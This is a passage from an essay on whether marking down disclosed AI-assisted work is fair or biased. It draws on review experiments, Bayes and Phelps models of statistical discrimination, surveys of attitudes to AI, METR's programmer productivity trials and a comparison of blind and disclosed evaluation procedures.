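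The one-point gap may reflect a difference in quality rather than a penalty for AI. A single review is a rough measure of quality, so the weak papers with AI text may have been worse than the other weak papers. Researchers who leave obvious AI prose in a manuscript may also be careless with their experiments.

### How much the AI did, and who is responsible

The experiments in which people or AI systems learned about AI use differ in several ways at once:

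| Study | Who judged | What AI had done | Was a person still responsible? | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann | People judging workers and organisations | Helped with varied tasks | Yes | Less trust |
| Acar and colleagues | Engineers, many of them not AI users | Helped to write code | Yes | Engineer seemed less competent |
| Butler and colleagues | Engineers, nearly all AI users | Helped to write code | Yes | None detected |
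| Akpinar and colleagues | Machine-learning experts | Edited or wrote an abstract | Not stated | More trust, but hardly any more if AI wrote it all |
| Leysen and colleagues | AI systems | From polishing text to everything | Yes, except where AI did everything | Lower ratings only for an agent or AI author |

In both experiments on code, AI had much the same role and a person remained responsible. Something else must explain why only one experiment found a penalty, such as the reviewers' experience with AI or how visible the AI note was.

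How much the AI did seems to matter more when people or AI systems are judging a text. The AI reviewers accepted AI assistance but not full AI authorship, and the machine-learning experts gained little trust in abstracts that AI had written alone. Leysen and colleagues also cite Altay and Gilardi's research on news headlines, which found that the label "AI-generated" does harm mainly because readers assume AI did everything. A vague disclosure could therefore hurt an author more than a precise one.

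Trust in a person may work differently. Butler and colleagues report that Schilke and Reimann found a drop in trust even when AI had only proofread the work. Proofreading hardly changes a paper's content, but someone who thinks any use of AI is improper has no reason to care how little it was used.

The evidence conflicts on whether people trust AI work more when a human is responsible for it. Butler and colleagues summarise an experiment from before chatbots in which programmers more often rejected code changes that a machine had supposedly made with no human involved. Yet Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted an AI system working alone more than a human who disclosed using AI for the same task. They suggest that when a person and an AI system work together, it becomes unclear who is in charge.

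The experiment with conference papers can't resolve this, because the statement that AI did everything was the only disclosure of AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility. The AI reviewers may have objected to the amount of AI work, the missing acceptance of responsibility, or both. Repeating the reviews with a sentence accepting responsibility added to that statement would help separate these explanations, and human reviewers could be given the same two versions.

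## When AI origin is a fair reason to mark work down

A reviewer who learns that an AI agent planned and ran a paper's experiments has some reason to worry about faults that may not show in the paper, such as a badly chosen setting or a result that nobody tried to reproduce. So the lower ratings that some AI reviewers gave to unchanged papers in Leysen and colleagues' experiment don't prove bias by themselves, because the reviewers could have been allowing for such faults.

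Economists face the same problem when they study hiring. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) describes two traditional explanations for why an employer might offer less to one of two equally good workers. In taste-based discrimination, the employer dislikes the worker's group. In statistical discrimination, the employer cares only about productivity but can't fully observe it, so he uses the group as a clue. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) adds that employers can hold mistaken beliefs about a group without disliking it. Its review of nearly three decades of economics papers on discrimination found that fewer than 7% allowed for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

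All three explanations predict a lower offer. Similarly, an editor may mark down an AI-written article because she dislikes AI, because she knows such articles are often wrong, or because she mistakenly believes they are after trying a chatbot in 2023. A disclosure penalty shows how large her discount is but not which of these reasons caused it.

### How much the label should count

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the AI-made submissions to a journal are sound, compared with 60% of the human-made ones. The editor quickly checks each submission, passing 90% of sound work and 30% of unsound work. Out of 1,000 AI-made submissions, 300 are sound, and 270 of those pass. But 210 of the 700 unsound ones also pass, so only 56% of the AI-made work that passes is sound. The same calculation gives 82% for human-made work.

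The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

chance that work is sound if it passes = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × u)

Here b is the base rate of sound work, s is the share of sound work that passes, and u is the share of unsound work that passes. The table also includes a thorough check, which passes 99% of sound work and 1% of unsound work.

| Chance that the work is sound | Before any check | After passing the quick check | After passing the thorough check |
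|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 30% | 56.3% | 97.7% |
| Human-made | 60% | 81.8% | 99.3% |
| Gap | 30 points | 25.6 points | 1.6 points |

An editor who has checked an article only quickly can reasonably trust it much less if AI wrote it, even if she found nothing wrong. The more thoroughly she checks it, the less its origin should matter. After a thorough check, she can't justify marking it down heavily just because most AI-made articles are bad.

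The economist Edmund Phelps described a similar pattern in 1972 for cases where a test gives a score instead of a pass or fail. In his model, which Onuchic sets out, the best estimate of a worker's productivity is a weighted average:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the score becomes more accurate. If the score is perfect, w is 1 and the group average has no effect.

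The gap can widen at some steps, though. Suppose that only 2% of AI-written security reports and 10% of human-written ones describe a real flaw, and that the thorough check wrongly passes 1% of unfounded reports. Among the reports that pass, 67% of the AI-written ones and 92% of the human-written ones are real, so the gap has grown from 8 percentage points to 25. Of every 100 AI-written reports, 98 are unfounded, so the check still passes about one bad report for every two good ones. In such cases, the gap closes only if the check is almost never wrong.

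The example also assumes that the quick check catches AI and human mistakes equally well. If AI-made work is more polished, its mistakes may be harder to spot. Suppose 60% of both kinds of work is sound, but the quick check passes 50% of unsound AI-made work and only 30% of unsound human-made work. Then 73% of the AI-made work that passes is sound, compared with 82% of the human-made work. A discount can therefore be fair even if AI makes no more mistakes than people.

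Phelps's formula also implies that if appearances are a poorer guide to the quality of AI work, w is lower, and a reviewer should give less weight to both good and bad appearances. A reviewer who ignores the polish of a good-looking AI report but counts every clumsy sentence against a bad-looking one isn't following the formula.

### Which base rate to use

Nobody has measured how often AI work in general is weak, but data on research papers give a rough idea. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of about 9,800 ICLR submissions, a randomly chosen human reviewer gave a rating of 3 or lower to 52% of the papers with detected AI text, compared with 28% of the other papers. A reviewer who expected papers with obvious AI prose to be weaker would have been right on average, at least in the judgment of other reviewers.

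These other reviewers may have recognised the AI prose and marked it down, so the base rate may partly reflect their bias. Sharma and colleagues also warn that less experienced authors may be more likely to use AI and may write weaker papers for reasons unrelated to it. The AI text would still be a useful clue for a reviewer who knows nothing else about the authors. But if she knows they are experienced, she shouldn't count their AI use as a sign of inexperience.

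Among accepted papers, human reviewers gave those with detected AI text an average rating of 6.48 and those without it 6.47. A fair discount for AI text would mostly disappear once a paper had passed a demanding check, and these ratings fit that pattern. They are weak evidence that reviewers are fair, though, because the conference chose the papers partly by these ratings, which would bring the two averages closer together anyway.

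"AI was used" is often too broad to be informative. In the AI-use statements that Leysen and colleagues read, no author reported working without AI. If every author uses AI, its use can't help a reviewer tell good papers from bad ones, but what the AI did and how carefully someone checked it may still help.

The right base rate also depends on whether a paper's AI use was disclosed. Leysen and colleagues cite research by He and Bu on journals in early 2025, which found about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Authors who disclose may be more careful than those who don't. If so, a reviewer who applies the average for all AI-assisted papers to the few that disclose it will mark them down too much.

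### Tests for telling fair doubt from bias

It is fair to mark AI work down mainly on qualities the judge can't easily check. A reader can't easily tell whether a historical article is accurate, or whether a striking phrase in a poem came from another poet, so an AI label can reasonably affect her opinion of both. But she can see for herself whether a sentence is clear, so if she finds the same sentence less clear under an AI label, the label has distorted her judgement. Haverals and Martin found this distortion in AI judges that praised a feature under a human label and criticised it under an AI label.

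Another test is to give reviewers more evidence of the work's quality and see whether they still mark it down. Onuchic describes a model in which discrimination based on beliefs shrinks as information about a person's performance becomes more accurate, while discrimination based on dislike need not. Bohren and colleagues recommend giving judges more evidence of the same kind, such as ten customer reviews of a worker instead of one. Researchers could do this with code by showing reviewers the results of one automated test, then of 50. If reviewers still marked down the AI version after it had passed all 50, and the tests covered everything that mattered, fear of hidden bugs would be a poor explanation.

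*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments on party cues, which tell people which party supports a policy. The cues had less influence on people who received information about the policy, but thinking harder did not by itself reduce that influence. If AI labels work similarly, showing a reviewer that an AI-written program works may lead her to mark it down less than telling her to think carefully about it would.

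People who still mark AI work down after it has been verified aren't always making a mistake, because they may be protesting openly, as the festival jurors did with their pledge. The test shows only that doubt about hidden faults can't explain the lower mark.

Once judges find a fault, they should also treat it the same way whoever made it. If a paper cites a study that doesn't exist, readers can't look it up, whether a chatbot or a researcher invented it. To test for a double standard, researchers could plant the same false citation in papers labeled as AI or human work and ask reviewers how serious it is. Butler and colleagues ran a similar test at Microsoft with deliberately faulty code and detected no penalty for AI, though many reviewers may have missed the label.

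Reviewers may still fairly draw different conclusions about the rest of the paper depending on whether a chatbot or a person made the error. A false citation from a chatbot suggests that nobody checked the other references, while one from a person could suggest fraud. The test should therefore measure how serious reviewers think the fault itself is, separately from what it implies about the rest of the paper.

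A fair judge also changes her mind when the base rate changes. Bohren and colleagues tested this in a hiring experiment. Some participants answered questions as "workers", and others, as "employers", looked at 20 workers' profiles and said how much they would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave details such as nationality, gender and age but not how well the worker had done on the questions.

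Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When the researchers asked employers what they expected, the employers wrongly thought the Americans had done much worse. The researchers then told them each group's true average and asked for offers to ten more workers. The employers changed their offers in the direction the facts supported, which suggests that many had been mistaken rather than hostile to Americans.

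The same method would work for AI. Researchers could ask reviewers what share of an AI model's code contains a serious bug, tell them the true figure, and see whether their ratings of the next piece of code change. In the British news experiment, a short explanation of generative AI reduced the penalty, which fits mistaken beliefs better than settled dislike. The test applies to AI's admirers too, who should trust a model less when they learn that its reports of success are often wrong.

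### Why motive is hard to prove

If a judge's discount fails one of these tests, it is unfair or has nothing to do with hidden faults, but the failure doesn't show that she wants AI work to be bad. She may mark it down out of habit, or she may have copied a low opinion of AI from colleagues. Psychologists have struggled for decades to separate wishes from other causes of the same behaviour.

Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, "The Case for Motivated Reasoning", did much to establish that people's wishes affect their conclusions. Kunda also recognised that people who want different things usually start with different beliefs, and that these beliefs could explain why they read the same evidence differently. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that someone who wants the truth about climate change may still reject a scientific report because she distrusts its source.

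Suppose a new benchmark finds that AI-written code is as reliable as human-written code. A maintainer who has just rejected 50 bad AI pull requests has good reason to suspect the benchmark is flawed, while a programmer whose AI tool has worked well for months has good reason to believe it. Each may accuse the other of ignoring evidence, but both are using their experience to judge a claim they can't check.

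Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common kinds of experiment because both change more than what participants want to believe. In one, researchers tell participants that the same methods led to a conclusion they like or one they dislike. In the other, researchers attribute the same information to a source from the participants' own party or the opposing one. People may think their own party is better informed, for example, so they could trust its endorsement without wanting it to be right.

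Label experiments on AI closely resemble the second kind. Telling a reader that GPT-4 wrote a story may make her want to dislike it, but it also changes what she believes about the effort and skill behind it. Any of these could explain a lower rating. The experiments are therefore good evidence that labels affect judgement, but much weaker evidence that motivated reasoning is the cause.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tried to avoid this problem by varying the order in which people received information. Someone who is only learning from the information should reach the same conclusion in either order. But if an endorsement makes people want to support a policy, it may affect how they read the arguments that follow, so it should have more influence when it comes first.

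In the first experiment, participants read about real American ballot proposals and learned which party tended to support them. An endorsement from a participant's own party had more than twice as much influence as an argument in favour of the proposal. But the endorsement had no more influence when it came before the arguments than after them, so the researchers found no sign of motivated reasoning.

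In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12% when participants knew their side before reading. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may encourage motivated reasoning more than party loyalty does. If this is also true of AI, people who argue about it in public, on either side, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary readers who see an AI label.

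Researchers could run the same test on AI work by revealing the label either before or after people read a story. They would need to keep reading time equal, because a busy reader who sees the AI label first may skim. She would then judge the story differently from someone who had read it closely, even if she had no wish to dislike it.

Little and Nunnari also describe a design by Michael Thaler that comes closer to isolating motive. To apply it to AI, researchers might first ask a programmer to guess what share of AI-written patches contain a serious bug. Suppose she says 40% and thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. The researchers then send her a message that it is higher, or that it is lower, and ask whether the message came from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies. Because she thinks both directions are equally likely, the message gives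 her no clue to its source. If people like her consistently believe "higher" more readily than "lower", they probably want AI code to be bad.

These methods work only with many judgements. An editor who rejects one AI-assisted article may be acting on dislike of AI or on a belief about such articles, which may be accurate or mistaken. The author probably can't prove which, but can reasonably ask what fault the editor was worried about and whether she looked for it.

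### Fairness to the author of good work

Even a perfectly accurate discount can be unfair to an individual author. Suppose the journal in the example has time only for the quick check and publishes only work that is at least 75% likely to be sound. Of the articles that pass the check, it will publish all the human-made ones and reject all the AI-made ones. For every 1,000 submissions of each kind, it will reject 270 sound AI-made articles to keep out 210 unsound ones, while publishing 120 unsound human-made articles. The journal will reject those 270 sound articles because of what other people submitted, through no fault of the articles' authors.

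This is a standard objection to statistical discrimination against people, and Leysen and colleagues apply a version of it to AI. They ask whether a reviewer should rate a paper lower because a master's student, rather than the professor, collected the data. Many conferences hide authors' names so that reviewers will judge the work instead of the people, and they suggest that this reasoning may also apply to AI-use statements. They think a reviewer who doubts an AI agent's experiments should examine the evidence, code and data instead of just lowering the rating.

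The comparison with hidden names is only partly convincing, because authors choose to use AI and that choice can be part of their method. A reviewer who learned that a team had used an unreliable thermometer would be right to doubt the team's measurements. But she should drop that doubt if the team had tested the thermometer against a good one. She should also drop her doubt about AI work if the author can show that someone checked it.

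Marking down all AI work may also make it worse. Onuchic describes a hiring model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury in which workers decide whether to pay for training that employers can't observe directly. If employers expect few members of a group to be trained, those workers gain less from training, so fewer of them get it and the employers turn out to be right. The same could happen with checking AI work. An author who spends a week checking her AI-assisted paper gains little if reviewers mark it down as much as an unchecked one, so she may stop checking or stop disclosing that she used AI.

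The main reply to the fairness objection is that reviewers don't have time to examine everything. Suppose an editor can do 100 thorough checks, and plenty of human and AI submissions have passed the quick check. If she uses all 100 on human work, she will find about 81 sound articles. If she splits them equally between human and AI work, she will find about 68. By treating both kinds alike, the journal would therefore lose about 13 sound articles, and their authors would have a complaint too.

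This is a good reason for her to check human-made work first, but not to give an AI-made article a lower mark once she has checked it, or to tell its author it was bad when she never read it properly.

Saving time in this way can also exaggerate a real difference between groups. Onuchic summarises research by Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues on employers who decide how closely to read each application. When most applicants are rejected, employers gain more from reading the more trusted group's applications closely, so they are more likely to miss good candidates from the other group. When most applicants are accepted, employers gain more from looking harder for faults in the less trusted group. In both cases, the less trusted group does worse than if employers had read every application equally closely.

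The editor also may never find out that her base rate is wrong. If the share of sound AI-made work rose from 30% to 60%, she wouldn't notice unless she checked some of it. Onuchic describes a similar problem in a model by Junpei Komiyama and Shunya Noda, in which firms that underestimate a minority stop hiring its members and so never learn their mistake. The editor could avoid this by spending 20 of her 100 thorough checks on AI-made work. At the old base rate, the journal would lose about five sound articles, but she would learn roughly whether her estimate was out of date.

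## Whether hostility follows self-interest, group identity or experience

An editor who never checks AI-made articles can't find out that they have improved, and people who avoid AI may keep an outdated opinion of it for the same reason. But bad experience is only one possible source of hostility. Three explanations make different predictions:

- If hostility comes from self-interest, it should be strongest among people whose jobs or status AI threatens and weakest among those who profit from it.
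- If it comes from group identity, it should follow people's party, profession or friends, even when they have nothing at stake themselves.
- If it comes from experience, it should change as people use AI more, and as the AI work they meet gets better or worse.

Surveys test these predictions only roughly. Their published results compare averages from different years instead of tracking individuals, so they can't show whether someone's opinion changed after she lost a job or began using a chatbot.

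### Jobs and income

The video game industry offers a good comparison between occupations. The Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) surveyed more than 2,300 people who work in games, with a margin of error of 3 points. Asked "What impact do you think Generative AI is having on the game industry?", 52% of respondents said negative and 7% said positive. The negative share was 64% among artists, 63% among designers and writers, and 59% among programmers. Executives and business staff were the most favourable, with 19% of each group saying positive.

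This is roughly what self-interest predicts. Designers were also more likely than business operations staff to have lost a job in the previous year (20% against 8%), though only 6% of people affected by layoffs said their company had blamed AI or automation. But artists are also better than executives at judging art, and business staff use AI much more (58%, against 36% of the whole sample). The occupations with the most to lose therefore also have the most expertise, and some of them have the least experience of using AI.

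Many programmers outside the game industry like using AI tools. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked 14,428 people how they felt about using AI tools in their work, and 62% were favourable and 22% unfavourable (*Developer Survey 2026*, 2026). AI can do much of these people's work too, so being replaceable doesn't by itself make someone dislike AI tools. But the two surveys asked different questions, and a programmer can like what AI does for her own work and still think it is bad for her industry.

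Novelists have a financial stake in the issue and strong views about authorship. In Clementine Collett's 2025 survey of 258 published novelists in the UK, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. The novelists who expect this haven't convinced themselves that AI is useless, although some may exaggerate its abilities out of fear.

Changes in opinion by age also give some support to the self-interest explanation. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports what share of each age group expects AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and what share is more concerned than excited about AI.

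| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Job fears and overall concern both rose most among adults under 30. Among those aged 50 to 64, job fears rose least and overall concern fell. Four age groups are too few to prove much, but fear for jobs is a plausible reason why young people's opinion of AI has worsened.

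Self-interest is a poor explanation for the views of the oldest group. Most Americans over 65 have retired, and they are the least likely to expect AI to reduce jobs, yet they are the most concerned about AI. Some may be worried about their grandchildren, but critics of the backlash don't usually mean that by self-interest.

Differences by income are evidence against the argument that professionals are defending their status. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 33% of upper-income adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 42% of middle-income and 40% of lower-income adults. Many well-paid people do office work that AI can increasingly do, but as a group they aren't especially hostile, so any status threat must be concentrated in particular professions.

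### Party, country and social circle

American opinion of AI doesn't divide neatly by party. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans had been the more concerned party in Pew's surveys since 2021. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm society (43% to 37%).

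Party matters more clearly in views about who should control AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats are now less confident than Republicans that the US government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal from earlier surveys. Donald Trump had returned to office between those surveys and this one, so many people were probably judging his administration rather than the technology.

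Differences between countries are much larger. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. In South Korea, 16% of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% in the United States. Koreans use much the same AI models and also have jobs to lose, so neither self-interest nor the quality of AI's work easily explains the gap. Culture and trust in government might explain it, as might different experiences of earlier technology.

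People's colleagues may influence their views on AI more than their political party does, but national pollsters rarely ask about colleagues. Kumar and colleagues argue that in some professions opposition to AI has become a sign of loyalty. One game designer told GDC, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." A marketing manager who was outspokenly against AI admitted using ChatGPT to test ideas. These comments show that some people in the industry feel pressure to sound more hostile to AI than they act. They don't show how common this pressure is or whether it changes what people privately believe.

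To test the effect of colleagues properly, researchers could follow people as they moved between workplaces with different attitudes to AI. If a programmer's opinion shifted towards that of her new team while she did the same work with the same tools, group identity would be a better explanation than self-interest or her own experience. But she might be learning from her colleagues' experience, so the researchers would also have to ask what they had told her.

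### Frequency of use

People who use AI often are usually less hostile to it. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29. Among those who never used AI, 59% said it made them angry and 4% said it excited them. Among daily users, 18% were angry and 44% were excited.

People who hate AI are less likely to use it, so lower hostility among users doesn't show that using AI reduces hostility. Pew Research Center (2026) found that six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year. Many will therefore probably keep opinions they haven't tested for themselves, whether or not they are right.

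Young people's opinions of AI got worse even among those who used it daily. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of daily users who felt excited fell by 18 points and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11. Anger across the whole age group rose from 22% to 31%. Daily users' anger hardly changed and the amount people used AI stayed about the same, so most of the new anger must have come from people who use it less often, and using AI more can't have caused it. Those people may have seen more bad AI work by others, but they may also have become more worried about jobs.

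American men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 47%, according to Pew), but more women than men expect AI to harm society (43% against 36%). Women are less likely to use chatbots daily (20% against 27%), which may explain part of the difference in opinion.

The change in programmers' opinions fits experience better. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) shows that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who viewed the tools favourably fell from 77% to 72% and then 60%, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. Programmers' most common complaint in 2025 was about quality, specifically answers that were "almost right, but not quite", as CIO Dive reports. Self-interest could also explain the fall, since better tools are more threatening. Experienced programmers were the most sceptical,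 perhaps because they notice more mistakes, or because they have more status to lose.

Favourability then rose two points, to 62% in 2026. The tools had improved greatly by then, so the experience explanation predicts a recovery, while self-interest would predict more hostility as AI got better at programmers' jobs. But the rise is small, and Our World in Data warns that Stack Overflow's respondents aren't a random sample, because regular visitors are more likely to see the survey. Many programmers now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site, so those who still visit may like AI less than those who have left.

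The 2026 results also show that programmers' trust in AI depends heavily on whether they can check its output. Of 14,304 respondents, 48% trusted the output when they could easily verify it, 12% didn't trust it for most work, and 7% trusted it even for important decisions. Stack Overflow presents this as a rise in trust from 31% in 2025 to more than 87%. But the new question let people choose between several kinds of limited trust, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

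### Heavy users who remain hostile

Young adults seem to contradict the idea that familiarity makes people like AI. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, those under 30 were the most likely of any age group to use chatbots (66%) and to expect AI to harm society (48%). Among people over 65, only 23% used chatbots and 35% expected harm.

Most of this contradiction disappears when we look at individuals instead of age groups, because the young people who use AI heavily are mostly not the ones who are hostile to it. In Gallup's survey, 22% of young people used AI daily and 18% of those daily users were angry about it, so angry daily users made up about 4% of the age group. Angry people who never used AI made up about 11%, nearly three times as many.

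Some are, though, and anger isn't the only form that hostility takes. Among Gallup's daily users, 28% said AI made them anxious. In the whole sample, 56% agreed that AI helps people finish work faster, while 80% thought it very or somewhat likely that tools designed to do this would make learning harder. Someone who believes both can use AI every day to finish her coursework and still be hostile to it because she worries about its effect on her education, even if she doesn't think it does bad work.

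People may also use AI because their job requires it. A senior artist in Ukraine told GDC, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." Using AI more often might increase this artist's resentment rather than reduce it. A survey that records only how often people use AI will group this artist with enthusiasts.

Fear about work may explain why young people stand out. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) quotes Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, who says the oldest members of this generation are the angriest and suggests this is because of poor prospects for entry-level workers. GDC's small survey of game courses found a similar difference between generations. Of the 50 or so students, 57% said AI was having a negative impact on the industry, while 53% of about 100 teachers called its impact mixed. The students were about to look for jobs, which the teachers already had,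 but they also used AI less, so this comparison can't separate self-interest from experience either.

### AI experts and the public

The largest gap in opinion may be between AI experts and the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had presented or published work at AI conferences. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Some 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public.

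AI experts know more about AI than most people, but they also earn their living from it and spend much of their time with others who do. Their optimism could therefore come from experience, self-interest or group identity, and so could an illustrator's hostility. The experts' optimism doesn't necessarily mean that people would worry less if they knew more.

Even among experts who work on AI, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect. Neither expertise nor a career in AI is therefore enough to make someone optimistic.

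The February survey of the public suggests that knowing more about AI may have little effect on hostility. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 39% expected it to harm society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect benefits (20% against 13%) because fewer of them were unsure. However, someone can hear a lot about AI without learning how it works or how good it is.

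### The comparison with genetically modified food

People have also rejected genetically modified (GM) food because of how it was made, and researchers have studied that opposition for decades. The gap between experts and the public over its safety was even wider. In surveys Pew published in 2015, 88% of American scientists but only 37% of adults said GM food was safe to eat.

Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found in 2016 that 64% of Americans opposed genetically modified food, and that 71% of those opponents wanted to prohibit it whatever its risks and benefits. Better evidence of safety probably wouldn't persuade them, just as a flawless picture wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that art needs a human author.

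Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that the strongest opponents of GM food scored lowest on a test of scientific knowledge but thought they understood it best. The same pattern among AI's critics would support the accusation that they don't know what they are talking about. To look for it, researchers would have to test what people know about AI's current abilities instead of asking how much they have heard. They should also test enthusiasts, who may overestimate their knowledge too.

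Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont, relative to the rest of the country, after the state made companies label it in 2016. The labels may have given people a sense of control, or made GM food seem ordinary by showing them how much of it they had been eating.

The comparison with GM food fails in several ways. The safety of GM food is mainly a factual question, and in 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that it was riskier to eat than other food. No single finding like that could cover AI work, which ranges from correct proofs to invented references. AI also changes much faster, so an opinion that was accurate two years ago may be wrong today. Few shoppers who rejected GM food were competing with it for work, so a good argument against their fears does little to address the complaint of an illustrator who has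 lost her commissions to AI.

### The interests of investors and executives

The same three explanations apply to people who like AI. Investors and executives profit from it, mix with others who profit from it, and often use it themselves. For example, *A16z’s Ben Horowitz sees ‘AI anxiety’ consuming Silicon Valley founders* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Horowitz's prediction that AI is very likely to make life "way, way, way better for everybody". Horowitz co-founded a large investment firm whose investments include AI companies, so he has a financial interest in people believing this.

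Horowitz argues that technology has always destroyed familiar jobs and created new ones, as when machines replaced most farm workers. This argument from history is reasonable, but it assumes that AI will leave people enough other work. He also acknowledges that if companies no longer employed people, it would be unclear who would buy their software.

Kumar and colleagues think AI executives are more likely to have come to believe their own hype than to be lying. They explain the critics' views the same way, and the explanation has the same weakness here, because a confident prediction can come from wishful thinking, inside knowledge, or both.

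Enthusiasts' explanations of other people's reluctance need checking too. Lichtenberg attributes workers' resistance to AI mainly to a fear of becoming obsolete. He cites a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which 54% had avoided their company's AI tools at least once in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. This doesn't show that they were afraid, since the tools might have been bad at the task. The survey comes from WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software and so benefits if employers think reluctance is a problem.

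People who use AI also tend to report impressive results. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92% of daily users said they were more productive than their peers. The survey recorded only what workers believed, though daily users may well be more productive on average, either because AI helps them or because ambitious workers adopt new tools early.

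### METR's trial of programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared such beliefs with measured results. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, and the true figure plausibly lay between 2% and 39%.

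Dubach (2026) notes that the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they thought it had taken about 80.

These programmers overestimated how much AI helped them with their own work, even though they were experts in the field. The trial is therefore better evidence of a mistaken belief than any survey of enthusiasts or critics. But it doesn't show that they wanted AI to succeed. Letting AI write the code may feel quicker because it takes less effort, and people may not notice the time they spend waiting for answers or correcting them. Similarly, a critic who overestimates how often AI makes mistakes doesn't necessarily want it to fail.

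The trial is out of date, because the programmers mostly used tools from early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The original programmers finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and the new ones about 4% faster. Both results could be due to chance, since the plausible range for each ran from a substantial speedup to a 9% slowdown.

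METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI helped. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put others off. It believes AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but says the experiment is very weak evidence of how much more.

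The programmers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if earlier programmers had greatly overestimated how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI cut working time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted it would shorten substantially.

The people who refused to work without AI, like people who refuse to use it, don't see what would happen if they did the same work the other way, so both groups can stay confident without testing their beliefs.

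Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers, academics and company founders (METR, 2026). The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the typical answer was an increase of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. People may be using AI to do more low-value tasks, such as building a dashboard that a project doesn't really need.

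METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample wasn't random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so keen users of AI may have been more likely to reply.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates either more accurate or too cautious. METR can't tell which without measuring their work.

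## How to judge AI work fairly

METR ran a trial to compare what programmers believed about AI with how long their work took. Editors and prize juries usually have to judge AI work without such a trial, but they can still choose a procedure that limits how much anyone's hopes or dislikes affect the result. They have to decide who should know that AI was used and how much of the work to check directly.

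### Four procedures

| Procedure | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Blind evaluation | Authors of good work, from judges who dislike AI | Judges lose a clue about hidden faults and can't apply a rule against AI |
| Disclosure to everyone | People who want to know a work's origin, including those who object on principle | Ratings may fall for reasons unrelated to quality, which gives authors a reason to stay silent |
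| Disclosure to organisers but not to judges | The score, while organisers can still enforce rules and order extra checks | Authors and the public have to trust the organisers, and judges don't know where to look harder |
| Direct verification | Anyone who relies on the work, whoever made it | Time and expertise, and the check may miss whatever it wasn't designed to find |

Blind evaluation works best when judges can see everything that matters, such as whether a poster is striking. It's less suitable for a research paper, because a referee who doesn't know that an AI agent ran the experiments has less reason to ask for the records. It also fails if judges can tell that AI made the work, as they sometimes can from emojis in code comments.

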